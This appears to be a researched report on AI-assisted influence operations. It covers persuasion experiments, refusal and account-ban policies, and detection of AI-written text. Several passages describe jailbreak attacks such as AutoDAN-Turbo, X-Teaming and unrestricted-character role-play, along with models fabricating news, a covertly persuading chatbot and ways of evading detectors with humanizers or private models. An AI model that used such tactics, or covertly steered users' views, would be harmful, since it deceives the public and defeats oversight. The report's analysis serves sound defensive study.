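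Each story contained an unusual word. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together until the campaign claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the company's jewellery, and it is difficult to discuss that claim without naming Cartier. The researchers could therefore count posts on X without reading them all:

share of the conversation = posts that mention Zelensky and Cartier ÷ all posts that mention Zelensky

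Before a story appeared, almost none of the posts about Zelensky concerned the made-up event it described. In the week afterwards, an average of about 8% did across the 11 stories.

This is the strongest evidence that laundering can work on a large scale, because the near-zero starting point makes it hard to attribute the rise to anything else. But posts by people mocking or debunking the jewellery story count the same as posts by people who believe it, as do posts by influencers working for the campaign. Linvill describes the 11 stories as very well documented, and stories that spread are more likely to be documented, so the average for everything the campaign planted may be lower.

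The result also reveals little about AI, because people seem to have written the stories that spread, and influencers promoted them.

JD Vance, now the US vice-president, repeated one of Storm-1516's fake stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. That alone would place the story in Category Five by Nimmo's definition.

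Linvill argues that the campaign aims to change what people talk about, whatever they believe. A politician who sees thousands of posts about Zelensky's jewellery may conclude that voters care about it and act accordingly, even if most voters are unconvinced. This is plausible, and it would make belief less important than the order of the three steps suggests. But the 8% figure measures only the conversation, not how politicians respond to it.

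### What happens when people read the article

The experiment that most closely resembles reading a planted article is now mainly of historical interest. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six articles that investigators had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. They gave GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, a sentence or two stating each article's main point, along with unrelated propaganda articles as style examples. More than 8,000 American adults then reported whether they agreed with the main points.

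Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's version therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83% of the original's 23.0-point effect. When a person improved the prompt or discarded the weaker articles, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the originals under some conditions. In a later study by Wack and colleagues, readers likewise found DCWeekly's AI-written articles about as persuasive as the ones it had copied.

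In both experiments, survey participants saw the article and gave their opinion soon afterwards. Outside a survey, most people would scroll past it. Those who stopped to read it might recognise the website as unreliable, hear a denial the next day or forget the article.

Suppose 8,000 people live in Marrowby and 400 of them read the *Courier*'s story. If it persuaded readers as well as GPT-3's articles did, about 76 more people would believe its claim about the vote, just under 1% of the town. Better prose could raise that number a little, but running the story on the front page of a newspaper that everyone reads could raise it twentyfold.

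### What happens when the AI can argue back

Newer experiments study AI that talks to people, and some of the effects are much larger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. AI was better than the debate champions at changing opinions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

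The main advantage of persuading someone in conversation is that the persuader can find out why the person disagrees and respond to that reason, which a planted article doesn't allow. The people linked to the MEK who had Claude imitate an activist came closer to conversation, but few of the operations in the threat reports worked that way.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people that tested whether a chatbot still persuades people when it hides its purpose. The chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and after eight weeks it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved their opinions by 21 points.

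The difference between the covert chatbot's 1 point and the open conversation's 21 may be due as much to the amount of argument as to the secrecy. The covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and most people probably don't discuss that with a chatbot very often, while the open conversation was entirely about it.

In the covert condition, as with a planted article, people don't know that someone is trying to influence them. Readers of Ervin B. Hoskins's column, for example, didn't know that an Iranian operation was trying to influence them. Unlike a column, though, a chatbot can reply. The table lists the closest real counterpart to each experiment.

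| What people did in the experiment | Effect | Closest real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Read propaganda written by GPT-3 | 19 points more agreement than with no article | A planted article, provided somebody reads it |
| Faced persuasion by AI or by human experts | AI raised nearly three times as much money as canvassers | A fake activist who contacts people one at a time |
| Used a covertly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks | 1 point | A chatbot whose owner has given it a hidden agenda |
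| Had one openly persuasive conversation | 21 points | A political campaign's own chatbot |

The researchers used different questions, subjects and comparison groups, so the similar figures of 19 and 21 do not show that an article persuades almost as well as a conversation.

The ability to persuade also has honest uses. In *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), the psychologist David Rand discusses research in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates, and other work in which they used evidence to lastingly reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A resident who believed the duck story might give it up after a patient conversation with a chatbot that drew on the council's minutes.

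### From belief to action

There is much less evidence about what people do. The donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment were real, so they are better evidence than survey answers, but giving a little money during a study is a smaller step than changing a vote.

The best-known study of whether influence campaigns change votes predates modern language models. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed American Twitter users repeatedly during the 2016 election and identified which of them could have seen the agency's posts. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and most exposure was among people who already strongly identified as Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study could have missed a very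 small effect, and it did not cover stories that reached people through newspapers or politicians.

In 2026, Peruvian schools supposedly held events after receiving Dark Clark's forged emails, which may be the closest thing that year to a concrete action prompted by such content. Even if the operators' account is true, the schools were following what looked like an official instruction, so the case is better evidence about forged authority than about persuasion.

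### Two readings of the same record

People who think the threat is overstated can cite most of this evidence. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) write that researchers had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated and deceptive. The campaigns in the report had become faster and larger, but its subtitle calls their output "AI slop". In the skeptics' view, AI-written text was already persuasive enough with GPT-3, and most operators' problem is a lack of readers.

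Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, takes a more open position in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She accepts that generative AI can improve the quality of foreign campaigns as well as increase their quantity, but regards the campaigns' influence on public opinion as unsettled. Separating production from persuasion seems right, because the threat reports contain plenty of evidence about production, whereas the experiments on persuasion took place in settings that few operators have managed to create.

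The low ratings are still little reassurance. Most posts, videos and articles by honest people also fail to spread, and an operator who can produce them cheaply needs only an occasional success. An average rating of One or Two is therefore consistent with a campaign like Storm-1516, in which most of the websites attracted no attention but a few stories made up a noticeable part of the conversation.

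An operation with a small audience may also be preparing for a larger one. OpenAI considered the Burke Institute's infrastructure more significant than its reach because the operators could expand it over time. The warning is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and many fake institutions presumably never find an audience.

Chatbots may change how misinformation spreads. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt argues that repetition by a chatbot can make a claim more believable than any social media post could.

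No experiment has measured how many Texans the chatbots' answers convinced. The Breakout Scale has no category for such answers because Nimmo designed it for content that spreads in public, where an investigator can follow it from one community to the next. A chatbot answers one person at a time. Outsiders can count the posts that mention Zelensky and Cartier, but only Google and Microsoft could find out how many people asked about Talarico and what they read in reply.

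## What refusals and account bans can do

AI companies can see requests that nobody else sees, and they have two main ways to act on them. They can train a model to refuse a request, or they can ban the account that sent it. Refusal has the advantage of acting before the text exists. But the case for refusing to write Tull's article about the clockwork ducks depends on three premises:

1. The model can tell that the request is deceptive.
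2. Tull cannot easily get the same text elsewhere.
3. Refusing such requests costs honest users little.

None of these measures has to work perfectly. A refusal is worth having if it delays Tull by an hour without hindering anyone else. But a model that is bad at recognising deception must either write Tull's article or turn away many honest people who ask for something similar.

### What companies tell their models to do

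The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come first, and neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override them. Guidelines come last, and a user can override one without mentioning it. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate may get one who swears. An assigned role can therefore change how a model writes, but neither a role nor an order to ignore earlier instructions is supposed to override a root rule.

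OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. The blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version had a top-level rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. Neither wording prohibits a user from asking for a persuasive speech.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but lets campaigns use OpenAI's tools for planning, translation and everyday writing under human direction. As worded, the ban covers true messages as well as false ones. It depends on how much text a campaign produces, which a model can't easily detect when it writes a single message.

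Anthropic puts more weight on deception. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company's Usage Policy forbids deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content made to influence political discourse, and spreading misleading information about voting. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow the values in its constitution, which requires equal depth and rigour for different political viewpoints. Tull would break the Usage Policy by using Claude to turn voters against the council with an invented story, even if Claude couldn't tell that he had invented it.

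When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, OpenAI tells its models to assume the best and comply. They should never ask about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. A model may work out the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but not for someone who mentions building one. Asking Tull about his intentions would achieve little, since he could lie, but the rule leaves the model with only the information he chooses to reveal. Fake news, like spam and scams, is hard to prevent through refusals because it depends on what people do with a text afterwards. OpenAI accepts this about spam and scams, and deals with them mainly outside the model.

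The rules are more permissive about editing. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or correct restricted or sensitive text that a user supplies, provided they add nothing harmful. It reasons that the user already has the text and could correct it with simpler tools. The exception covers material such as dangerous information and private data, not fake news. The reasoning still fits Tull's draft well, but it fits the LKM network less well because a spell-checker could not have added a political slant to thousands of real articles.

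OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec. The December 2025 update concerned teenagers and, among other things, told models to refuse violent or sexualised role-play with them. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, but the notes list no change to the rules on persuasion. A model that questions premises might add a warning that it can find no record of a vote about ducks. The warning would help a resident who had heard the rumour, but Tull could just delete it.

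### Judging the answer instead of the request

Developers used to train models mainly to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this sorting can fail, using two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. The model answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more sinister.

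The researchers, who work at OpenAI, proposed grading the answer instead. During training, one model scores each answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The scores in this example are invented:

| Answer to a dangerous question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare apology | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
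| General safety advice and a safer alternative | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Training reinforces the answers that earn the highest reward, so the model learns to give whatever help it safely can. The model should still refuse if a user openly states an intention to cause harm.

To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers to each. The new method made answers safer when a request could have had either a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe as before when the purpose was clearly malicious. Models trained with it were also more helpful, and their remaining mistakes were less serious. Because the first comparison changed only the safety training, it is good evidence that the training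 caused the improvement.

But the topics that Yuan and colleagues list, such as wrongdoing, hate speech and private data, do not include misinformation. The method may not work as well there, because the models that score an answer are given only the prompt and the answer. A neat article about a council vote that never took place would be scored as both safe and helpful, and would earn nearly the full reward, unless those models could detect that the vote was invented.

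The other difficulty is that a false article does not become safer with less detail. A model can explain fireworks in general terms and leave out the dangerous measurements, but if it wrote only that the council "has decided to make changes to the pond's wildlife", the story would be just as false, and perhaps harder to disprove.

Some requests make it clear that the article will be false. JailNewsBench prompted models to add fabricated details to real news stories, and GPT-5 still produced usable text about half the time, despite its newer training. Developers could reduce that rate without solving the harder problem of recognizing articles whose falsity depends on facts outside the conversation.

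*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing what the model refuses to write. This could spare honest users some frustration, but it does not help the model recognise a false article.

### Rules that a system learns from its failures

Instead of relying on general principles, a developer can give a model specific written rules and add more when something goes wrong. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, automated this process in a system that leaves the model's parameters unchanged:

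1. Before the model answers, software finds up to three rules relevant to the request and adds them to the system prompt, along with any broader rules they belong to.
2. The model answers, and a second model acting as a judge reads the whole exchange.
3. If the judge finds the result harmful, the software stores a record of the failure.
4. A model turns the record into a rule that describes when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.

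One of the learned rules covers users who tell the model to play a character without restrictions. The model should reject the character and explain why, then do any harmless task in the request. For example, if someone asked an "unrestricted" character to summarise the opening hours of polling stations, the model would drop the character and write the summary.

The system wrote another rule, on dishonest editing, after a model reworked encyclopedia paragraphs to insinuate, without support from the sources, that Donald Trump's campaign had coordinated with Russian officials. Under this rule, the model should refuse such edits and offer a neutral version. This is better than treating all editing as harmless, and it is practical because the user has to ask for the insinuation. The system recorded 289 successes in 303 uses of the role-play rule and 73 in 77 uses of the editing rule.

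The researchers also tested the system against two automated attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which reword a harmful request after each failure. The table gives the attacks' success rates on a general collection of harmful requests:

| Model | AutoDAN-Turbo, without and with the system | X-Teaming, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0% → 17.8% | 50.0% → 7.8% |
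| GLM 5.2 | 30.3% → 7.1% | 15.6% → 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.4% → 10.4% | 28.1% → 10.5% |

General rules helped more than records of past attacks. When the researchers let DeepSeek consult records of earlier failures, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell to 42.3%. Turning the records into rules cut it to 28.1%, and grouping related rules cut it to 17.8%. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be less effective against attacks unlike earlier ones.

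Tull's request would probably match neither rule, because he asks for a local reporter rather than a character without restrictions, and he states a false fact plainly instead of asking for hints.

The system also depends on its judge, which in these experiments was the same model it was judging. In one case, the judge labelled as disinformation a persuasive article arguing that outside military intervention had played a limited role in the Syrian civil war. The article was one-sided and many historians would dispute it, but it acknowledged that foreign involvement was undeniable, and a newspaper could print it as an opinion column. Because the system turns such verdicts into rules, a judge that mistakes a contested opinion for a false claim could teach the model to refuse honest political writing.

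### Election and influence-operation tests

In April 2026, Anthropic published Claude's results on two kinds of misuse test. One used 300 harmful prompts about elections, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. The other simulated influence operations in which the user worked towards the goal over several turns, using tactics such as fake personas and fabricated content.

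| Share of appropriate responses | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Single election requests | 99.8% | 100% |
| Simulated influence operations | 90% | 94% |

The lower scores are more relevant to persistent operators. If each conversation had an independent 6% chance of producing an inappropriate response, an operator who held 20 conversations with Opus 4.7 would have about a 71% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, and some inappropriate responses may be minor, but an operator can keep trying after many failed attempts. The test may overstate how often misuse succeeds in practice, because Anthropic adds monitoring and a system prompt when it deploys the models.

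Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure ability, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic concluded that even these two would need substantial human direction.

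All these results come from Anthropic's own tests, and the company's summary does not include the prompts. If the harmful requests openly asked for misinformation, a perfect score would be weak evidence of how the model would handle requests that hide their purpose.

### Whether operators can get the text elsewhere

A refusal is less effective if another model will do the same work. The campaign against Japan's prime minister went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and CopyCop moved to models on its own servers.

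Some open-weight models comply more readily than others. In tests by Le and colleagues, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded with 98% of harmful requests on an undefended DeepSeek V4 Flash but only 19% on an undefended Kimi K3. This difference offers no protection against an operator who can choose between them, and a skilled operator can also alter a model to make it refuse less.

A refusal can still make misinformation harder to produce. The alternative may write worse text or take time to set up, and Tull, who is acting on a personal grudge with only a laptop, might give up at that point. A company paid to influence an election has more reason to continue. Refusals therefore probably deter amateurs more than professionals, although no one can confirm this from the threat reports, because people who gave up early would rarely appear in them.

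Refusals and bans also hinder some tasks more than others. Translation and rewriting don't require an especially capable model, so an operator loses little by switching to another one. Running a campaign without human help is much harder, and in Anthropic's test only its two strongest models managed most of the tasks. Refusals by leading developers should matter more for such campaigns, at least until open-weight models can do the same work.

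### What refusals cost honest users

The best result for honest users comes from Anthropic's election test, in which Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 300 legitimate requests and declined the 300 harmful ones. This suggests a model can refuse election misinformation without refusing ordinary campaign work.

Learned rules made models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. On harmless tasks from a benchmark for AI agents, Le and colleagues found that adding rules learned from harmful tasks raised the refusal rate from 0% to 5.1%. On a set of 250 harmless chat prompts, the share that the model answered fell from 97.6% to 96.0%. When the system kept learning during the harmless agent tasks, performance fell a little further. The judge had marked some legitimate tasks as harmful because one step looked suspicious, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

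None of these tests reports separate results for journalists, novelists, satirists or fact-checkers, who have the strongest legitimate reasons to ask for false text. A novelist may need several convincing reports of events that never happened, which campaign staff rarely need. A test that includes only campaign material could therefore miss most of the harm to novelists.

Even after a good test, a developer would have to choose one response for Tull and the novelist when their requests match. The right choice depends on how many people like each of them there are. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests for invented news reports, and its model refuses 90% of those from propagandists and 1% of those from everyone else:

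| Requests from propagandists | Propagandists refused | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 |

The model is equally accurate in both rows, but in the first it refuses about 11 honest people for every propagandist. Outsiders cannot tell which row is closer to reality without knowing how many of these requests come from propagandists.

Refusals may also hinder honest users more than operators. An operator who expects resistance will rephrase the request, as the one in Malaysia did, and may lose only a few minutes. A teacher who wants a sample hoax for tomorrow's lesson may not know that rephrasing could help, or may feel accused, and give up without getting the text.

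### What a provider can see across many requests

A provider can look at far more than the conversation the model sees. Over a week, Tull might ask for an article about the duck vote, a biography of a reporter, angry comments in the voices of 12 residents, and a program that publishes the comments under different names. A novelist could plausibly ask for the first three, but the program is harder to explain and makes the earlier requests look more suspicious.

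Repetition can also reveal misuse. The output of the fake-news operator in Bangladesh implies at least 100 runs of the same program. A classroom exercise might explain one run but is unlikely to explain 100 spread over 29 accounts.

To find patterns like these, Anthropic flags possible violations with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Its threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. OpenAI has an equivalent team, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms*.

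Investigators can also check facts outside the conversation, which a model often can't do. They can find the *Marrowby Courier*, read the council's minutes and confirm that the paper's star reporter does not exist. This makes up for part of what a refusal lacks, but it takes time, and Tull may have published the story by then.

Volume alone is a poor sign of deception, because honest marketing agencies also write batches of posts in different styles. Investigators need evidence of a false identity or a false claim to distinguish a deceptive campaign from honest marketing.

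### Bans, shared leads and operators who return

A company that bans an operation can do more than close its accounts. Anthropic wrote in its September threat report that it had used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards and had, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners.

Companies often share indicators, which are traces that others can search for, such as the names of malicious programs in a hacking case. For a fake newsroom, the most useful indicators would be website addresses and social media handles. If OpenAI told Anthropic about the *Courier*, Anthropic could search for conversations that mention it, even if Tull had registered with Anthropic under another name. Such cooperation can work, as it did when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator.

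Banning one account does little if the operator has others, as the operator in Bangladesh did, so the provider also has to link the accounts. Foreign phone numbers and VPNs make that harder and can help a banned operator register again unnoticed.

An operator can also use someone else's account. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, criminals stole a customer's API key, the code that identifies a paying user's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Propagandists could do the same. The activity would appear to come from a legitimate business, and if the provider didn't notice the theft, banning the account would punish the victim.

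OpenAI observed in February 2026 that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A ban by one provider therefore removes one tool, and the operator can move that stage of the work to another company's model. It helps if providers share website addresses with each other, because the *Courier* keeps its address whichever model writes its articles. This doesn't work if Tull runs a model on his own computer, where no provider can look for the address.

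Companies also have to decide when to ban someone. If OpenAI had banned the Chinese user as soon as ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, it would have missed the later status report. Waiting makes sense when the model is providing little help, but is much harder to defend when the model is writing the propaganda.

### Privacy and political speech

To find a few operators, a provider has to examine the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. A classifier may scan a dissident's unpublished speech or a journalist's notes about a confidential source, and an employee may read them if they are flagged. Linking someone's conversations over months intrudes further than checking a single request, because it can reveal their job, politics and friends.

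Sharing information increases the risk. A list of fake websites exposes few innocent people, but account details or conversations could do serious harm if they reached a government that persecutes its critics. Anthropic's threat report describes state bodies that used Claude to monitor dissidents, so the concern is realistic. Providers could reduce the danger by sharing publicly visible evidence first and releasing private data only in serious cases, under clear legal rules.

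Anthropic writes that its approach lets it focus on actual misuse without hindering millions of ordinary conversations. That may be true, but its election update doesn't report how many honest accounts the classifiers flag or how many bans the company later reverses. Without those figures, outsiders cannot weigh the operations Anthropic stops against the people it wrongly investigates.

The companies also decide what political work people may do with a widely used tool. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging can apply to a truthful campaign, and a small party without paid writers may miss the help more than a large one. The ban has a reasonable basis, since a provider can measure volume more easily than truth. But no voter or legislature chose the rule, and a campaign that disagrees with it can only go to another provider.

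Companies may also have an interest in the outcome, as OpenAI did when it investigated critics of data centres. *AI company insiders can bias models for election* warns of a more direct abuse: staff covertly adjusting a model's answers to influence voters. They might do so on their own initiative, or because a politician had offered the company favourable regulation or threatened it with unfavourable regulation. The essay describes a possible threat rather than a known case, but the people who control a model's political rules would be well placed to carry it out.

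Publishing the rules lets the public check whether models follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. The tests are useful because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the Spec is partly a target that its models may not yet meet. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that publication offers little protection if the company can later keep its real rules secret.

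Anthropic is working with three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle free expression and political conversations. The review covers what the models write, so it may not show whether Anthropic bans the right people.

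## Detectors, watermarks and labels

An AI company can review weeks of an operator's requests, but editors, fact-checkers and readers see only what the operator published. They may want to know whether a machine wrote it, who is behind it and whether it is true. Detectors, watermarks and labels can help with the first question. Investigators need other clues to identify the people responsible, and someone still has to check the claims against sources, such as a council's minutes for a claim about how it voted.

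### How detectors recognise machine writing

A detector estimates from the wording of a text whether a model wrote it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes two ways to build one. One is to train a classifier on examples of human and machine writing so that it learns how their phrasing differs. The other is to run the text through a language model and measure the probability the model assigns to each token. Models usually pick likely tokens, so text that is predictable throughout may have come from a machine. But people with a limited vocabulary may also write predictable text, which is why some detectors flag non-native writers of English unusually often.

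Until recently, asking a chatbot whether AI had written something was a poor substitute for a detector. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tried it with 72 models released since July 2024. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the wording correctly only 55% of the time, but the newest models do about as well as specialised detectors. The table shows how often some of them were right in a sample of 860 documents:

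| Model or detector | Written by a person | Written by AI | Written by a person, then reworded by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 85.6% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 (commercial detector) | 100% | 96.5% | Not scored |
| ProseLens (academic detector) | 100% | 93.4% | 48.2% |

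In the last column, any human text that has passed through a model counts as AI writing, even if the model changed very little. In one collection's lightest edits, the model changed no more than about 2% of the words in half the documents. Some of the errors in that column are therefore disagreements about what counts as AI writing. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score Pangram in that column.

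They also ran a larger test on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. These are very good results, although a detector with a true error rate of about 1 in 3,000 could also flag none in a sample this size. One of the researchers works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, but the collections are public, so others can repeat the test.

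Companies that sell detectors advertise similar figures. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists several, including 99.98% accuracy for an earlier version of Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. A small outside check in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by either product on 200 human texts or on unedited articles from three recent models. But 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, which would matter a great deal to anyone scanning millions of posts.

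### Short, reworded and privately trained text

Most of these results come from long, unedited documents. Those in the larger test averaged 751 words, while a propagandist's post on X may be 20 words long.

*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) measured how length affects the detection of AI-written posts like those that automated accounts publish. It used AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI post a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one. The best detector's AUC was about 7.5% higher for posts of more than 150 characters than for posts of 50. Every detector tested did better on longer posts, and text from larger models tended to be harder to detect.

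Rewording also helps AI-generated text evade detectors. A 2025 study, *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested three detectors on 49 samples involving DeepSeek. They scored between 94.1% and 99.7% on the original text, and noticeably lower after the researchers had it paraphrased. With so few samples, the differences between the detectors mean little, but the drop agrees with other research.

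Companies now sell paraphrasing for this purpose. According to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), monthly leaderboards compare between 11 and 14 "humanizers", programs that reword AI text so that detectors won't flag it. The paper points out that a humanizer may change a number, drop a name or reword a quotation with little effect on the usual automatic measure of similarity. An honest user could therefore publish a false article after starting with an accurate one.

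A more skilled operator can train a private model. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics, as a reasonably sophisticated attacker might. Detectors could find the posts if their developers knew the model and had access to it. When the researchers assumed that the attacker had fine-tuned a model and kept it private, detection became much less reliable, and people did no better. The private-model scenario is closer to CopyCop, which very likely ran altered models on its own servers.

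The simplest way for Tull to evade a detector is to ask a chatbot to invent a scandal about the ducks and then write the article in his own words. A detector that judges wording should then correctly classify the article as human-written. Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge where a text's ideas came from, and the results varied widely by model. For human prose based on a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas with 98% accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon with only 30%.

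### Most AI text is honest

Suppose a detector scans 100,000 posts. An operation used AI to write 100 of them, and honest people used AI to draft 20,000. The detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text:

| Who is behind the post | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The operation, using AI | 100 | 95 |
| Honest people, using AI | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| People writing without AI | 79,900 | 799 |
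| Total | 100,000 | 19,894 |

The detector finds nearly all the propaganda, but only 95 of the 19,894 posts it flags, or about 1 in 209, come from the operation. Deleting every flagged post would remove about 200 posts by honest people for each one by a propagandist.

A better detector would barely help. Even if it flagged all 20,100 AI posts and no others, the operation's posts would still make up about 1 in 201 of those flagged. The 799 false alarms are a small part of the problem, because most flags correctly identify AI text posted by people who have done nothing wrong, such as a shopkeeper who had a chatbot tidy up an announcement.

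Detectors are more useful when an investigator already has a reason to suspect a particular site. Pangram, for example, classed 69% of the 94 articles on *The Wire by Acutus* as fully AI-generated. If people had written every article, a detector with a 1% error rate would have flagged about one. The result is therefore strong evidence that the site relied on AI, though not that any article was false.

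Tracing a text to the company whose model wrote it works only for some companies. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other developers, the best model was right 35% of the time. Three of the strongest models attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts written by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. An investigator who relied on these attributions could ask Anthropic about an operation that had never used its services.

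### Asking a model whether its own news is false

None of these detectors tests whether a text is true. Kaneko and colleagues came closer when they had models judge their own fake news. GPT-5 did best of the nine models, with an F1 score of 68.2, but that may be barely better than calling every article fake. Because half the articles were fake, doing so would score 66.7 on the common version of F1, which measures only how well a model finds the fakes. Kaneko and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

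Among the classifiers that read a model's activations, the one for DeepSeek-70B did best, scoring 82.6 compared with 62.0 for the model's own answers. For each layer, it averaged the activations across the whole article, multiplied each average by a learned weight and converted the sum into a probability that the article was fake. The researchers then combined the results from all the layers.

A fact-checker could run such a classifier only on an open-weight model, because it needs access to the model's internal numbers. All the fakes in its data came from the model itself, so its score doesn't measure how well it would do on an article that Tull wrote himself.

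### Clues that point to people

Investigators usually expose an operation by comparing many texts and accounts, and the clues they use would often work just as well if no AI were involved.

Timing is one of them. The French agency LKM's supposedly independent newsrooms published almost identical articles about Congo within three minutes of each other. Two honest papers may print the same news agency report at the same moment, but they would normally credit the news agency. Even if a model rewords each copy, the sites still publish the same facts, in much the same order, at the same time.

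Websites can also share technical identifiers. A site's code may contain the account number that its owner uses to count visitors or collect advertising money. If the *Marrowby Courier* and Tull's second website contain the same number, one person probably manages both, though a web designer may reuse an account number for several honest clients. Investigators can compare registration dates and servers too, but these are weaker signs, since thousands of unrelated sites may rent space on one server.

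Translation errors can reveal a text's original language. OpenAI found an article on the Burke Institute's website that called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after the colours of its three parties, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be very unlikely to choose the word, so OpenAI concluded that somebody had machine-translated the article from a Slavic language. A Telegram channel in the same network, posing as an American outlet, used similarly unnatural English when it promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

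A phrase mistranslated from Russian suggests that the writer worked in Russian, but it isn't evidence that a government was involved, because people in many countries write Russian. Such errors may also become rarer, because a good language model would probably translate the phrase correctly. Operators who have a model polish all their text remove these mistakes but may introduce new ones, such as the instructions that CopyCop left in its articles.

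Pictures and names can also give an operation away. The photograph on the Burke Institute's page for Kate Howell was identical to one on a speaker's page from 2017, which gave her real profession. Models also tend to reuse names for invented people. In tests by Desai and colleagues, other models identified Gemini's news articles partly by these common default names. Investigators can therefore look for the same invented witness appearing in several towns.

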